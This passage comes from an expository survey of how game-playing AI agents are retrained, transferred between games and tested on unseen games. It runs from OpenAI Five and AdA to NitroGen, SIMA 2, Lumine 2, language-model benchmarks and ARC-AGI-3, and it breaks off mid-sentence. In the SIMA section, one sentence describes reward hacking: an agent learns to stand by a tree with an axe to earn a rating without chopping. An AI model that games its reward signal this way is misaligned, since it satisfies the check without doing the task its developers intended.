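When both goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for it grew stronger in the second stage, and the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent trained to find red crosses and then black crosses may keep looking for crosses and hardly learn to value black. Reversing the order of the two stages could change the final preferences considerably. Overall, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, the opposite of the earlier result with the yellow gem.

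A high score after retraining is weak evidence that the agent has given up its old goal. Testing whether it has requires levels that contain both the old and the new object.

### OpenAI Five's surgery and Rerun

OpenAI Five is the largest published example of retraining in a video game. During the ten months of the project, *Dota 2* received updates, and OpenAI also changed the network, its inputs and the available actions. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they carried the trained network through these changes with a set of tools they call surgery. The aim was a new network π̂ that would act exactly like the old network π:

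π̂(o) = π(o) for every observation o

Suppose a neuron adds up two inputs, 0.4x₁ + 0.7x₂, and an update to the game adds a third. If the new input gets a weight of zero, the sum stays the same, and training can adjust the weight from there. When the researchers added inputs or enlarged a layer, they could make the new network's output match the old one's exactly. For some other changes, they could only match it approximately.

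OpenAI performed more than twenty "surgeries" on its *Dota 2* agent, about one every two weeks, so that it could keep training the same agent after changes to the game or the network. One surgery moved the agent to a new version of the game eight days before the match against the world champions, when there was no time to train a new network.

After the match, OpenAI trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch using the final versions of the game, the network and the training settings.

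| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training dates | 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019 | 18 May to 12 June 2019 |
| Computing, in petaflop/s-days | 770 | 150 |
| Major surgeries | more than 20 | none |
| Wins against the other system | under 2% | over 98% |

Rerun used about a fifth of the computing and was still improving when OpenAI stopped it. Berner and colleagues say it took two months, which does not match the dates they give, but this does not affect the comparison of computing.

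Whether surgery saved computing and time depends on the alternative. Twenty fresh runs, each using as much computing as Rerun, would have taken 3,000 petaflop/s-days, almost four times as much as OpenAI Five used. The researchers roughly estimated that these runs would also have taken 40 months instead of 10. But OpenAI Five used as much computing as about five fresh runs, so on these figures, a project that expected only two or three major changes would have done better to start again after each one. If the final design had been known in advance, a single fresh run would have been best.

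Rerun's higher win rate suggests that carrying a network through many changes can limit how good it becomes. Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached. However, Rerun had the final settings from the beginning, while OpenAI Five spent months with earlier ones, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from the old training itself.

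OpenAI designed the reward at the start of the project and made only minor adjustments when the game changed, so surgery is mainly evidence about changes to a game's rules and inputs rather than to the agent's goal. One smaller experiment changed what the agent was trying to maximise. Researchers took a skilled agent whose discount factor gave it a horizon of about three minutes and continued training it with horizons of up to 6 to 12 minutes. Its win rate against the original agent rose. Further training was enough for the agent to adapt, probably because nearly everything that helps a team win over three minutes also helps over twelve.

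### Old training in a new game

Moving an agent to a new game changes the goal, the screen and the controls all at once. Researchers usually measure the benefit of earlier training by comparing a pre-trained agent with one trained from scratch on the new game, and the results are mixed.

In *Actor-Mimic* (2015), Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov trained one network to imitate several DQN agents, each an expert in a different Atari game. They then used this network as the starting point for learning new games. It learned some of them, including *Breakout*, faster than a network that started with random weights, but in others the earlier training made little difference or did harm.

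Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) tried to keep the benefit of earlier training and avoid the harm in *Progressive Neural Networks*. For each new game, their method adds a new network, called a column, and freezes the weights of the old ones so that old skills stay intact. The new column can use or ignore what the old columns detect on the screen. However, the system grows with every game, and someone has to specify which column to use. The researchers trained columns on up to three Atari games and then moved to 12 others. Earlier training helped in eight of them and hurt in two. Ordinary fine-tuning helped in five.

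Sharing only the image encoder, the part of the network that processes images, does not always help either. In *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* (2020), researchers trained an encoder on recorded play and kept it fixed while new agents learned to act. An encoder trained on eight Atari games together gave worse results in three of them than encoders trained on one game each. The method worked better with simulated bodies, where an encoder trained on four tasks also helped with tasks it was not trained on.

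Pre-training on photographs can also prepare an agent poorly for games. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder* (2025) reports slightly lower scores with a pre-trained encoder in several Atari games, including *Boxing*. The researchers suggest that the agent tends to overlook its opponent because such encoders learn to classify one object per picture. Images of the encoder's features are consistent with this explanation, but the researchers leave a solution to later work.

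Old training is more useful when the new task is a variant of the old one. Taïga, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Investigating Multi-Task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, using the built-in modes and difficulty settings of Atari games. They trained IMPALA agents on several variants of a game and then fine-tuned them on variants they had not seen. With the same total amount of practice, agents that had trained on more variants did better on new ones. In some cases the advantage remained after 200 million frames of fine-tuning. Training on many variants also required larger networks than researchers usually use for Atari. The modes mostly change how a game plays rather than its goal, so the result applies more directly to altered games than to new goals.

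### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Fine-tuning on a new task can also destroy the agent's skill at the old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The network uses the same weights for every screen, so training on the new task also changes how the agent acts in the old one. If the agent no longer practises the old task, nothing corrects these changes.

Even an agent that stores each estimate separately in a table loses its old estimates when the reward changes. In the earlier example of the fork, the lower path is worth 9.14 under the finish reward and nothing under the coins reward. If each attempt moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the new return, an estimate of 9.14 falls to 0.90 after 22 attempts on that path. An agent that should head for the flag again then has to relearn the old estimate.

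Researchers measure forgetting by training an agent on one task after another and repeatedly testing it on all of them. *ARROW* (2026) uses six versions of CoinRun with different graphics or camera settings. The agent trains on each version for 90 rounds and plays all six every ten rounds. Running the sequence in reverse, or going through it twice with shorter stages, helps separate the effect of the order from the difficulty of each version.

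The usual remedies are to mix in old experience during training, to protect the weights that matter most for the old task, or to keep a separate copy of the network. For a single game, keeping a copy is often easiest because it needs only storage space and a way to choose between the networks.

A network that trains for a long time on changing tasks can also become worse at learning new ones. This is called loss of plasticity, and it differs from forgetting because the network has trouble with the task it is currently learning. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) demonstrated it by training a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. The network got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as good as a simple linear model, though the tasks had not become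 harder.

The researchers also found the problem in reinforcement learning, with PPO agents that controlled a simulated ant while the friction of the ground kept changing. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, kept the networks able to learn by resetting a very small share of the least useful units during training, so that some fresh units were always available. Two thousand changes of task are far more than the roughly twenty that OpenAI Five went through, so the size of the drop does not indicate how much a single change of goal would affect learning. Loss of plasticity may still have contributed to OpenAI Five's plateau, but the comparison with Rerun did not test for it.

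### New rewards without further training

Successor features and forward-backward representations store predictions of future events separately from the reward those events bring, so the agent should not need retraining when the goal changes. In the strictest test, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded play and must act well as soon as researchers specify a reward.

The best-known results come from simulated bodies. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2023), Touati, Rapin and Ollivier compared several of these methods on tasks such as making a two-legged walker stand, walk or run. With good recorded data, forward-backward agents averaged 85% of the score of agents trained for each specific reward. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes forward-backward agents as stronger than successor features over a wider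 range of settings, but dependent on good exploration during the first phase.

Two papers from 2025 address this dependence. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* has the agent collect data where its predictions are most uncertain, and reports that the agent needs less experience this way than with other exploration methods. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* deals with errors that arise when an agent learns only from recordings and must judge actions missing from them. Both test their methods on simulated bodies and robots, so neither measures what happens when the reward changes in a video game.

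Evidence from games is older and more limited. Touati and Ollivier's forward-backward agent could move to chosen places in *Ms. Pac-Man*, but a place is a much simpler goal than a high score. Hansen, Dabney and colleagues (2020) tested the harder goal in *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features*. Their agents explored Atari games for a long time without seeing the score, then saw it briefly and used it to estimate the weights for their successor features. They reached human level in 14 games but stayed below it in most of the Atari set. This is evidence that what an agent learns without a reward can later help it earn one in a video game, although each agent was tested on the same game it had trained on.

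No comparable result exists for Mario. Arimura and colleagues trained their runner, collector and killer agents separately, so their experiment does not show whether one agent could switch between these styles when the reward changes.

### Choosing how to adapt an agent

A trained agent needs no more training for a new goal if the best behaviour stays the same under the new reward, if the agent takes the goal as an input and was trained on similar goals, or if it plans with an accurate simulator. An ordinary DQN or PPO agent trained to reach the flag meets none of these conditions when the goal changes to collecting coins.

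Fine-tuning is the natural first choice when the screens, controls and most of the necessary skills stay the same. A Mario agent that can already jump over pits should not have to relearn this to collect coins. The new training levels should make the old and new goals conflict, for example by placing coins where an agent that rushes to the flag will miss them. If the agent must still reach the flag on request, it needs either an input that specifies the goal and continued practice on both tasks, or a separate copy of the old network.

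Training a new network makes more sense when the new game has little in common with the old one, when fine-tuning stalls, or when training takes only minutes. In a fast simulator, a researcher can try both with the same amount of new play and keep the better agent. When training takes months, fine-tuning may be the only practical choice, even if a new network would eventually play better.

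## Agents trained on many games

If a single network could already play almost any game, researchers would not have to choose between fine-tuning an old agent and training a new one. They have tried to build such an agent by reinforcement learning on program-generated tasks, by training one network on a collection of existing games, and by training a network to imitate recordings of human players. The resulting agents have a wide range of skills. Their ability to play games left out of their training is harder to judge, because researchers have used "new" to describe anything from a rearranged room to an unfamiliar commercial game, and some agents practised on the new game before the test.

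### Generated tasks in XLand

In 2021, DeepMind introduced XLand, a three-dimensional simulator that creates its own tasks. Each task combines a landscape of ramps and platforms, some simple objects, other players, and a goal for each player, such as standing near a purple sphere. The agent receives its goal as an input, as in the goal-conditioned networks of Schaul and colleagues. It earns a reward on every step in which the goal is met.

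The agents trained by reinforcement learning on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. Each agent in the final generation met 3.4 million different tasks, where a task is a combination of game, world and fellow players. Without further training, these agents earned some reward on every held-out test task that a person could solve, and they did well in hand-made versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. Earning some reward is a modest standard, since an agent can do it by meeting its goal only briefly.

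In 2023 DeepMind followed with the Adaptive Agent, or AdA. A new version of the simulator gave each task its own rules, which the agent might have to discover. For example, two objects might turn into a third when they touched. AdA trained on a pool of 25 billion such tasks, and a separate program kept choosing ones that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that stage.

### Adapting through memory

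AdA gets several attempts at each task. Its weights stay fixed during a test, but the network takes in a long record of what it has recently seen, done and earned, and this record carries over from one attempt to the next. The same network can therefore act differently on the third attempt than on the first. Training encourages this because it maximises the total over all K attempts,

G = G₁ + G₂ + … + G_K

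where G₁ is the return from the first attempt, G₂ the return from the second, and so on. An experiment that earns nothing at first pays off if it raises the later returns.

If an agent has five attempts to find which one of three pairs of objects produces what it needs, and can test one pair per attempt, guessing at random each time succeeds about 1.7 times on average. An agent that remembers its earlier attempts is equally likely to find the right pair on its first, second or third attempt. It can then repeat that pair, so it succeeds four times on average. The DQN agent in Ghosh and colleagues' clothing game had no memory of its earlier attempts, so it repeated the same wrong label at every step.

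DeepMind compared AdA with people on 30 hand-made tasks that AdA had never trained on. Both improved from one attempt to the next, and AdA adapted about as quickly as people. The comparison covers only the speed of adaptation, since AdA had already trained for billions of steps in the same simulator.

AdA coped with new layouts, rules and goals all at once, which was more than any agent trained on one game had done. But it did not play a new game, because every task had the same controls, camera and basic physics. Every task also posed the same general problem of finding out what objects do to one another and using that knowledge. AdA's training gave it no practice in reading the screen of a different game, such as Mario, or in finding out what the buttons do there.

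### One network for many Atari games

Existing games differ more from one another than XLand tasks do. In 2018 Espeholt and colleagues trained a single IMPALA network on 57 Atari games at once. Its median human-normalised score was 59.7%, compared with 191.8% for IMPALA networks trained on one game each. Later that year, other DeepMind researchers rescaled the learning targets separately for each game, so that games with large rewards no longer dominated training. The median rose to about 110%.

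In early work, sharing one network across games therefore made agents considerably less skilled. Espeholt and colleagues did find that training on some tasks improved performance on others in a set of 30 from a single 3D simulator, where the tasks have the same controls and look similar. The Atari experiments showed that one network can learn to play many games, but they did not test it on games outside its training set.

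Reed and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained Gato on 604 tasks, including Atari games, image captioning and control of a robot arm. Gato learned the games by imitating agents that had each mastered one game by reinforcement learning. It reached at least half the expert's score on more than 450 of the tasks. The researchers left *Boxing* out of this training and then fine-tuned Gato on demonstrations of it. Gato did no better than a network trained from scratch, possibly because *Boxing* looks too different from the rest of the data.

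The Multi-Game Decision Transformer, by Lee and colleagues at Google, did better on this kind of test. It trained on recordings of DQN agents learning to play 41 Atari games. Because these recordings contain clumsy early play as well as skilled play, the network learns to predict the coming return along with the next action. During play, it chooses actions that fit a high return. Its average score was 126% of the human benchmark, excluding the lowest and highest quarters of the results.

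Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on five games they had left out, including *Pong* and *Ms. Pac-Man*. For each game, they used 1% of the recordings, or 500,000 steps (about nine hours of play). The earlier training improved the results, so the network had learned something useful for other Atari games. However, this tests how quickly the network learns a new game from recordings, not how well it plays one without training on it. The recordings must also come from an agent that has already practised the new game.

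### Imitating human players

Recordings of people avoid the need to train an expert for every game. The usual method is behaviour cloning, which treats play as a prediction problem. The network sees a screen o and has to predict the action a that the person took. Training reduces the loss

L = −log π(a | o)

where π(a | o) is the probability the network gave to that action. If the person jumped and the network had given jumping a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. Raising the probability to 0.5 lowers it to 0.69.

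This formula contains no reward, so a cloned agent pursues whatever the recorded players were pursuing. A designer who wants something else has to provide instructions, other recordings or further training with a reward. Cloning also gives the agent little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. An agent that makes a serious slip once in 1,000 decisions on average has a 37% chance of making 1,000 decisions without one, and after a slip it may face a situation that no recording covers.

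Most online videos don't show which keys the player pressed. In 2022, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this for *Minecraft* with Video PreTraining (VPT). They recorded about 2,000 hours of paid players' screens and key presses, then used the recordings to train a network that infers key presses from video. Inferring a key press is easier than choosing one because the network can use frames from after the action as well as before it. This network labelled 70,000 hours of online video, and a second network learned to play from the labelled video.

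VPT also shows what reinforcement learning adds to imitation. After imitation alone, the agent could gather wood and make simple tools. The researchers fine-tuned it on early-game play and then trained it with rewards for each step towards a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes to make. The agent then made one in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. A network that received the same reinforcement learning without the imitation earned almost no reward. Imitation let the agent reach the first rewards, and reinforcement learning then took it well beyond what it had copied. The experiment used only *Minecraft*, so it doesn't show whether these gains carry over to other games.

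### NitroGen and the 52% improvement

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler source of labels. Some players' videos include a picture of a gamepad that lights up as they press the buttons. The researchers collected 71,000 hours of such videos and trained a network to read the buttons and joysticks. It got 96% of button readings right in a test with known inputs. They then discarded stretches in which players did little, because an agent trained on all the footage did nothing too often. This left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games.

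They also covered up the gamepad in the training images. Otherwise, the agent could have learned to read the correct action from the corner of the screen, which would have worked in training but not in play.

NitroGen looks at a single image and produces the next 16 actions together. It does this by turning random numbers into actions in small steps. During training, the researchers mix the player's true actions a with random noise ε,

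x = (1 − t) · ε + t · a

where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the true actions). The network sees the image and the mixture x, and learns to predict the difference a − ε. If a pressed button has the value 1 and the noise is 0.2, the mixture at t = 0.5 is 0.6 and the correct answer is 0.8. In play, the network starts from noise and adds a sixteenth of its predicted difference 16 times. A method like this can settle on one of several sensible actions. A network that predicted the average action might steer straight into an obstacle that half the players had passed on the left and half on the right.

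The researchers first tested NitroGen without fine-tuning on 30 tasks from ten commercial games. It completed some tasks in several genres. It did about as well in games with newly generated levels as in games with fixed layouts that may have appeared in its training videos, which is evidence that it can handle new levels. The results for individual games are rough, though, because each comes from only 15 attempts. If the true success rate in a game were 50%, the measured rate would typically be off by about 13 percentage points.

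To test transfer to a new game, they trained the network on all the games but one, then fine-tuned it on the remaining game. They compared it with an identical network trained only on that game, with the same data and compute. The table gives the improvement in the task completion rate.

| Held-out game | Tasks | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Roguelike seen from above at an angle | average over different amounts of data | 10% |
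| 3D action role-playing game | average over different amounts of data | 25% |
| 3D action role-playing game, 30 hours of data | combat | 52% |
| 3D action role-playing game, 30 hours of data | navigation | 25% |
| 3D action role-playing game, 30 hours of data | tasks specific to the game | 5% |

The 52% in the paper's abstract is the best of these results, but it is a relative increase, so it could describe a rise from 25% to 38% of tasks or from 50% to 76%. Magne and colleagues show the underlying rates only in charts. The network was fine-tuned on 30 hours of recordings from the "unseen" game, far more practice than a person needs to get started.

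Training on many games helped NitroGen a lot on tasks where the new game resembled the old ones, but hardly at all where the new game had its own rules. The results by task are therefore more informative than the headline figure. Action role-playing games make up over a third of NitroGen's training hours, and combat and navigation work similarly in many of them.

NitroGen was trained entirely without reinforcement learning. It cannot follow instructions, so a user could not tell it to collect coins in one attempt and run for the flag in the next. It also has no memory beyond the current image, so it cannot adapt between attempts as AdA does. The researchers chose tasks in which the first image makes it fairly clear what to do.

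### SIMA 2 and written instructions

An agent that understands language can receive a new goal in words. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) built such an agent from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's general model for text and images. SIMA 2 sees the screen, reads an instruction such as "Craft a stone axe", and operates a virtual keyboard and mouse. It can also write out its reasoning before acting. When told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it inferred that this meant the red house.

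The model trained in seven commercial games and three research simulators. It first learned to imitate recorded human play. The team mixed in ordinary text and image data so that the model kept its general abilities, and added a small set of examples with written reasoning. Reinforcement learning followed, with each task consisting of a saved game, an instruction, and a program that checks whether the agent has succeeded. Commercial games rarely indicate success directly, so many of the team's automatic tests check for text on the screen, such as a message that an item is ready.

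In the training games, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1, the 2024 version. It came close to experienced human players overall but was clearly behind them in combat and gathering resources. Under the agents' time limits, people scored somewhat below their ability because some tasks allowed only three seconds and they lost time to inattention and slow connections.

Google DeepMind excluded two games from all of SIMA 2's training, including reinforcement learning. These were *ASKA*, a Viking survival game first released in June 2024, and *Minecraft*, which had 50 tasks with 15 starting situations each. SIMA 2 played both without fine-tuning. According to Mint's *Meet Google DeepMind's SIMA 2*, it had higher success rates than SIMA 1 in both games. This is evidence of progress on unfamiliar games, but SIMA 2 could still have failed most of the tasks. The close match with human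 players applies only to the training games.

The two games are also new to SIMA 2 in different ways. Gemini was trained on a great deal of text and many images about *Minecraft*, so it can explain what a pickaxe is for even though SIMA 2 was not trained to make one. Gemini is less likely to have learned about *ASKA*, which is recent. But *ASKA* involves gathering, crafting and building, like several of the training games, including *Valheim*, which is also a Viking survival game.

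### Lumine 2 and full-length games

Most tasks in the SIMA tests are short. In *Lumine*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) instead tried to get an agent through whole stories. They trained it in *Genshin Impact*, an open-world role-playing game, where it completed a five-hour storyline. Without fine-tuning, it then completed 100-minute missions in *Wuthering Waves* and the five-hour first chapter of *Honkai: Star Rail*. These results are stronger than a relative improvement because the agent reached the end. But *Wuthering Waves* plays much like *Genshin Impact*, and *Honkai: Star Rail* comes from the same developer as *Genshin Impact*, although its battles are turn-based.

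A team led by Weihao Tan of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore announced the successor on 2 December 2026, according to the Japanese games site AUTOMATON (Kaneko, 2026, *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる*). *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes an agent trained on more than 10,000 hours of play in 134 games. Using only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse, it finished the main stories of *Cyberpunk 2077* in 23.7 hours and *Marvel's Spider-Man 2* in about 23 hours. It plays in real time on a single consumer graphics card that also runs the game, whereas NitroGen needs the game to pause while it selects an action.

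Several of the results come from games or content absent from training. Lumine 2 completed the story of *Phantom Liberty*, an expansion of *Cyberpunk 2077*. The places, characters and missions were new to the agent, but the controls, weapons and basic rules came from the base game, which it had trained on, so this is closer to a test on new levels than on a new game. Zou also reports hours of meaningful progress in *Honkai: Star Rail* and *Phantom Blade Zero*, which are better examples of new games.

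Local Model Watch's *「Lumine2-GGUF」ゲーム操作特化型視覚言語モデル* (2026) summarises the developers' own description of the model, which says it was tested on 35 games, including 14 unseen ones. It also lists a separate system prompt for each game among the agent's inputs. A prompt that explained the controls or aim of an unfamiliar game would be reasonable help, much like the written instructions that people received in the SIMA tests, but it would make the task easier than working everything out from the screen.

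#### Completion times and success rates

Faisal (2026), in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, notes that nobody has independently reproduced the results and that the published material lacks success rates and retry counts for each game. The article compares Lumine 2's time on Cyberpunk 2077 with an average of about 27.3 hours for human players. The agent took about 13% less time, but people playing for fun have no particular reason to hurry.

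Completing a game's story is weak evidence that an agent is reliable, because these games let players retry after failing. An agent with a 20% chance of surviving a fight needs five attempts on average, and the four failures only add to its playing time. It could therefore finish a long game while losing most of its difficult fights. The Mario agents benefited similarly from having ten attempts at each level. Finishing does show that the agent had some chance of getting past every obstacle on its route, which is a considerable achievement in a game that lasts a day.

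#### The test of five skills

The team also measured close combat, shooting, menu use, navigation and driving separately, in games such as *Black Myth: Wukong*, *Counter-Strike 2*, *The Witcher 3* and *Forza Horizon 5*. According to HeadTopics' summary of Kaneko's article, all five skills improved during the first and broadest stage of game training. Further training clearly improved performance on most of the tasks, but the shooting score fell.

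One possible explanation is that the later training changed weights that shooting depended on, as in catastrophic forgetting. Another is that the later data contained too little shooting or rewarded a slower style of play. HeadTopics reports the direction of the changes but not the scores or the type of further training, which leaves too little information to choose between these explanations. The result does show that average performance can rise while one skill gets worse, which matters to anyone who wants to use a general agent for one particular game.

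#### What the agent remembers

Lumine 2 takes five screenshots a second and keeps those from the last 24 seconds, or 120 images. It also keeps up to 15 earlier passages of its reasoning, which reach back several minutes. Every 200 milliseconds, it sends a batch of keyboard and mouse commands.

Twenty-four seconds is about 1/3,600 of the *Cyberpunk 2077* run. If a character explains early on how to open a door and the agent reaches the door an hour later, the agent will probably have lost the explanation unless the game displays a reminder. Zou concludes that the recurring failures come from memory and in-context learning, and that basic control is no longer the main obstacle. AdA learns in context in XLand, using recent experience to change its behaviour without changing its weights. It trained on repeated attempts at the same task, so training strongly rewarded learning from earlier attempts.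 A recording of a person who already knows the game contains few examples of this kind of learning.

### What carries over between games

The tests on something new were not equally demanding.

| Agent | Tested on | Practice before or during the test |
|---|---|---|
| AdA | new tasks in the same simulator | a few attempts, kept in memory |
| Gato | *Boxing* | fine-tuning on demonstrations |
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer | five Atari games | fine-tuning on 500,000 steps per game |
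| NitroGen | two commercial games | fine-tuning on recordings, 30 hours in one test |
| SIMA 2 | *ASKA* and *Minecraft* | none |
| Lumine 2 | 14 commercial games and one expansion | no training on these games |

Only SIMA 2 and the two Lumine agents played a different game without first training on it, and all three had learned from human play in games much like the new ones. Their results fit those of a controlled study by Zhang and colleagues, described in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), an overview of the field. The study compared 120 training setups that differed in the amount of data, the variety of game worlds and the size of the model. More data improved performance in the games used for training. More variety also helped in related games but made little difference in distant ones.

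The study also found that training went through two phases. At first, the model improved in all kinds of games, including those unlike its training games, apparently because it was learning to use the interface, such as that moving the mouse turns the view or that a highlighted button can be clicked. Later improvements came from knowledge of particular game worlds and appeared only in the training games and similar ones. This would explain why NitroGen gained little on tasks specific to the new game.

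Training on a greater variety of games may not eventually produce an agent for every game. In CoinRun, the gap in performance between training levels and new levels closed because the same generator produced both, but commercial games have no common generator. Training on another hundred action games may prepare an agent very well for the next action game but hardly at all for a puzzle game that uses the same buttons. Magne and colleagues expect this problem with their own model, since games played on a keyboard and games that depend on planning are rare in its training data.

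### The contribution of reinforcement learning

AdA and multi-game IMPALA, the agents that depend most on reinforcement learning, played only in a single simulator or a fixed set of games. The agents that have played unfamiliar commercial games learned mainly from human recordings, and SIMA 2 and Lumine 2 also started from models already trained on text and images, so the success of these agents is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning alone can achieve across games.

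SIMA 2 is the only one of the recent agents with a clearly described stage of reinforcement learning. But it also differs from SIMA 1 in its base model, its data and its ability to reason in words, so the doubled success rate does not show how much reinforcement learning contributed. Testing SIMA 2 before and after that stage, on both training games and held-out games, would measure the contribution and show whether reinforcement learning in some games improves play in others.

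Imitation comes first partly because modern commercial games are slow and expensive to run in many copies, and they often have no single score for an agent to maximise.

The SIMA Team has tried to supply the missing rewards automatically. In a new game, one Gemini model proposes tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another model rates the recordings. SIMA 2 then trains on its own experience and learns new skills without human demonstrations. This could make it much easier to adapt an agent to a new game, but the agent no longer plays that game zero-shot because it has trained on it. The ratings also become the agent's training goal. If the rating model gives a high rating whenever the agent stands next to a tree holding an axe, the agent may learn to stand there without chopping.

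## General-purpose language models given unfamiliar games

Developers trained SIMA 2 and Lumine 2 on games after starting with models trained on text and images. Other researchers skip the game training and connect a general-purpose language model to a game, state the goal in words and let the model play with its weights unchanged. In early 2026, such models still failed at most games that were new to them. By September, one had used fewer moves than typical human players on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, although its score depended heavily on how much of its earlier work it could keep.

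### Playing from an instruction

A program called a harness connects the model to the game. Each turn, it sends the model the instruction, a description or picture of the current situation, and some record of what has happened so far. The model outputs a move or a short program, and the harness carries it out and includes the outcome in the next message.

The goal is therefore an input, as in the goal-conditioned networks of Schaul and colleagues, but it can be any sentence instead of a place on a map. If a user replaces "reach the flag" with "collect as many coins as you can", the same weights produce different moves without retraining. This works because the model's training text covers a wide range of goals and ways of achieving them. But changing the instruction doesn't add skills the model lacks, so a model that mistimes its jumps on the way to the flag will also mistime them when collecting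 coins.

A PPO agent is expensive to train but costs almost nothing to run, while a language model costs money at every move. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, costs $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that it reads and $50 per million that it writes, according to the blogger Simon Willison. At those prices, a turn with 10,000 tokens of history and 1,000 tokens of reasoning and reply costs 15 cents. A Mario agent that presses a button 15 times a second makes 900 choices a minute, which would cost $135.

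The models also reply too slowly for real-time games. Developers get around this by pausing the game, choosing turn-based games, or having the model write programs that play for a while on their own.

### The top 100 games as a test

Julian Togelius, one of the organisers of the Mario competition, and his colleagues argued in a 2026 paper that no current method can play a game it has never seen. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises their reasons. Two also appeared in the Mario and Atari experiments: trained agents overfit, and planners need a fast, accurate simulator. Language models are trained on text, not on sequences of game situations and actions, and they have no good way to build up knowledge over many hours of play. When they finish a well-known game, they often rely on tools built for that game and do much worse without them.

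Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports that the researchers expect "almost certain failure" from a language model facing an unseen game. They propose a harder test than any in use. A program should be able to win any of the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without earlier training on them, in about the time a person would need. NYU Tandon says a skilled player might need tens of hours. Without the time limit, an agent could practise each game for simulated years, and the test would again measure a training procedure.

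It is harder to tell whether a game is unseen when the player is a language model, because the model may never have played a popular game but still have been trained on dozens of walkthroughs for it. People can also read walkthroughs and draw on experience from other games, but the test is meant to measure learning, so it works best with games released after the model's training data ends.

Several results supported the sceptics at the time. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adapted a collection of arcade-style games for language models, with a description language that lets researchers quickly write new games and levels. Togelius, a co-author, answered "They fail" when asked how language models did on an updated game benchmark, according to NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*

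*AI GameStore* (2026) came closer to the proposed test. It generated 100 simplified games based on the top charts of Steam and the App Store and had seven leading models play short episodes of each. On most of the games, the best models scored less than 10% of the human average. They had particular trouble with games that require memory, planning or working out how the game world behaves.

### Language models in *Super Mario*

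*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on 12 well-known games, including a version of *Super Mario*. The Mario task was easier than the one PPO agents faced in earlier experiments, because Mario runs to the right automatically and the model decides only how high to jump. It receives the positions and sizes of obstacles and enemies as text. The model's score is the distance Mario covers before he dies, as a percentage of the maximum.

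The table compares three of the models with the average of three human novices. The *Pokémon Red* score covers the story up to the first major opponent, and the score for the puzzle game *Baba Is You* covers the first level.

| Player | *Super Mario* | *Pokémon Red* | *Baba Is You* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 38.9 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5 | 31.6 | 88.9 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0 | 83.3 | 73.3 |
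| Human novices | 100.0 | 86.1 | 100.0 |

GPT-5 matched the novices in the two slower games but covered less than a third of the distance in *Super Mario*. The models seem to have had trouble turning coordinates into well-timed jumps. Missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation, since *Super Mario* is probably one of the most written-about games. Screenshots did not help much. Gemini's score fell to 28.5 with images alone and rose only to 40.9 with both images and text, an increase well within the spread between attempts.

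In *lmgame-Bench*, Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on six games, one of them a platformer. They could switch helper programs for perception, memory and reasoning on and off to see which ability a model lacked. They found related weaknesses in reading the state of a game from images and in reasoning about space and time.

Park and colleagues also tested whether training on some games improves play on others. They fine-tuned two small Llama models on recordings of stronger language models playing ten of the games, then tested them on *Super Mario* and the number puzzle *2048*, which they had left out of the training. The smaller model's *Super Mario* score rose from 18.7 to 26.7 and the larger one's from 31.8 to 34.4. The researchers call the improvement significant, but scores varied between attempts by about 7 to 12 points either way, so the *Super Mario* gains could be due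 to chance.

In *2048*, both models rose from about 0.1 to about 3 out of 100, while novices scored 22.7. The researchers think practice on *Baba Is You* helped because both games have a grid and four directions of movement. They attribute most of the improvement on new levels of the training games to the models producing valid moves more reliably. The same may be true of the two held-out games, in which case the models had mainly learned to answer in a valid form.

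All of these models are now out of date, so the scores say little about what a current model would do in *Super Mario*.

### ARC-AGI-3

A newer benchmark removes the written goal as well. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents 135 small games designed to be unlike existing ones. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and the player can use at most five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so replying slowly is no disadvantage. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The instructions tell the model to win but not what winning means, so it has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things out.

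The foundation keeps 110 of the games private so that their solutions stay out of training data, and these games have little in common with the 25 public ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. The foundation's statement that humans solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

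The score depends on the number of actions. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model needs a, the level score is

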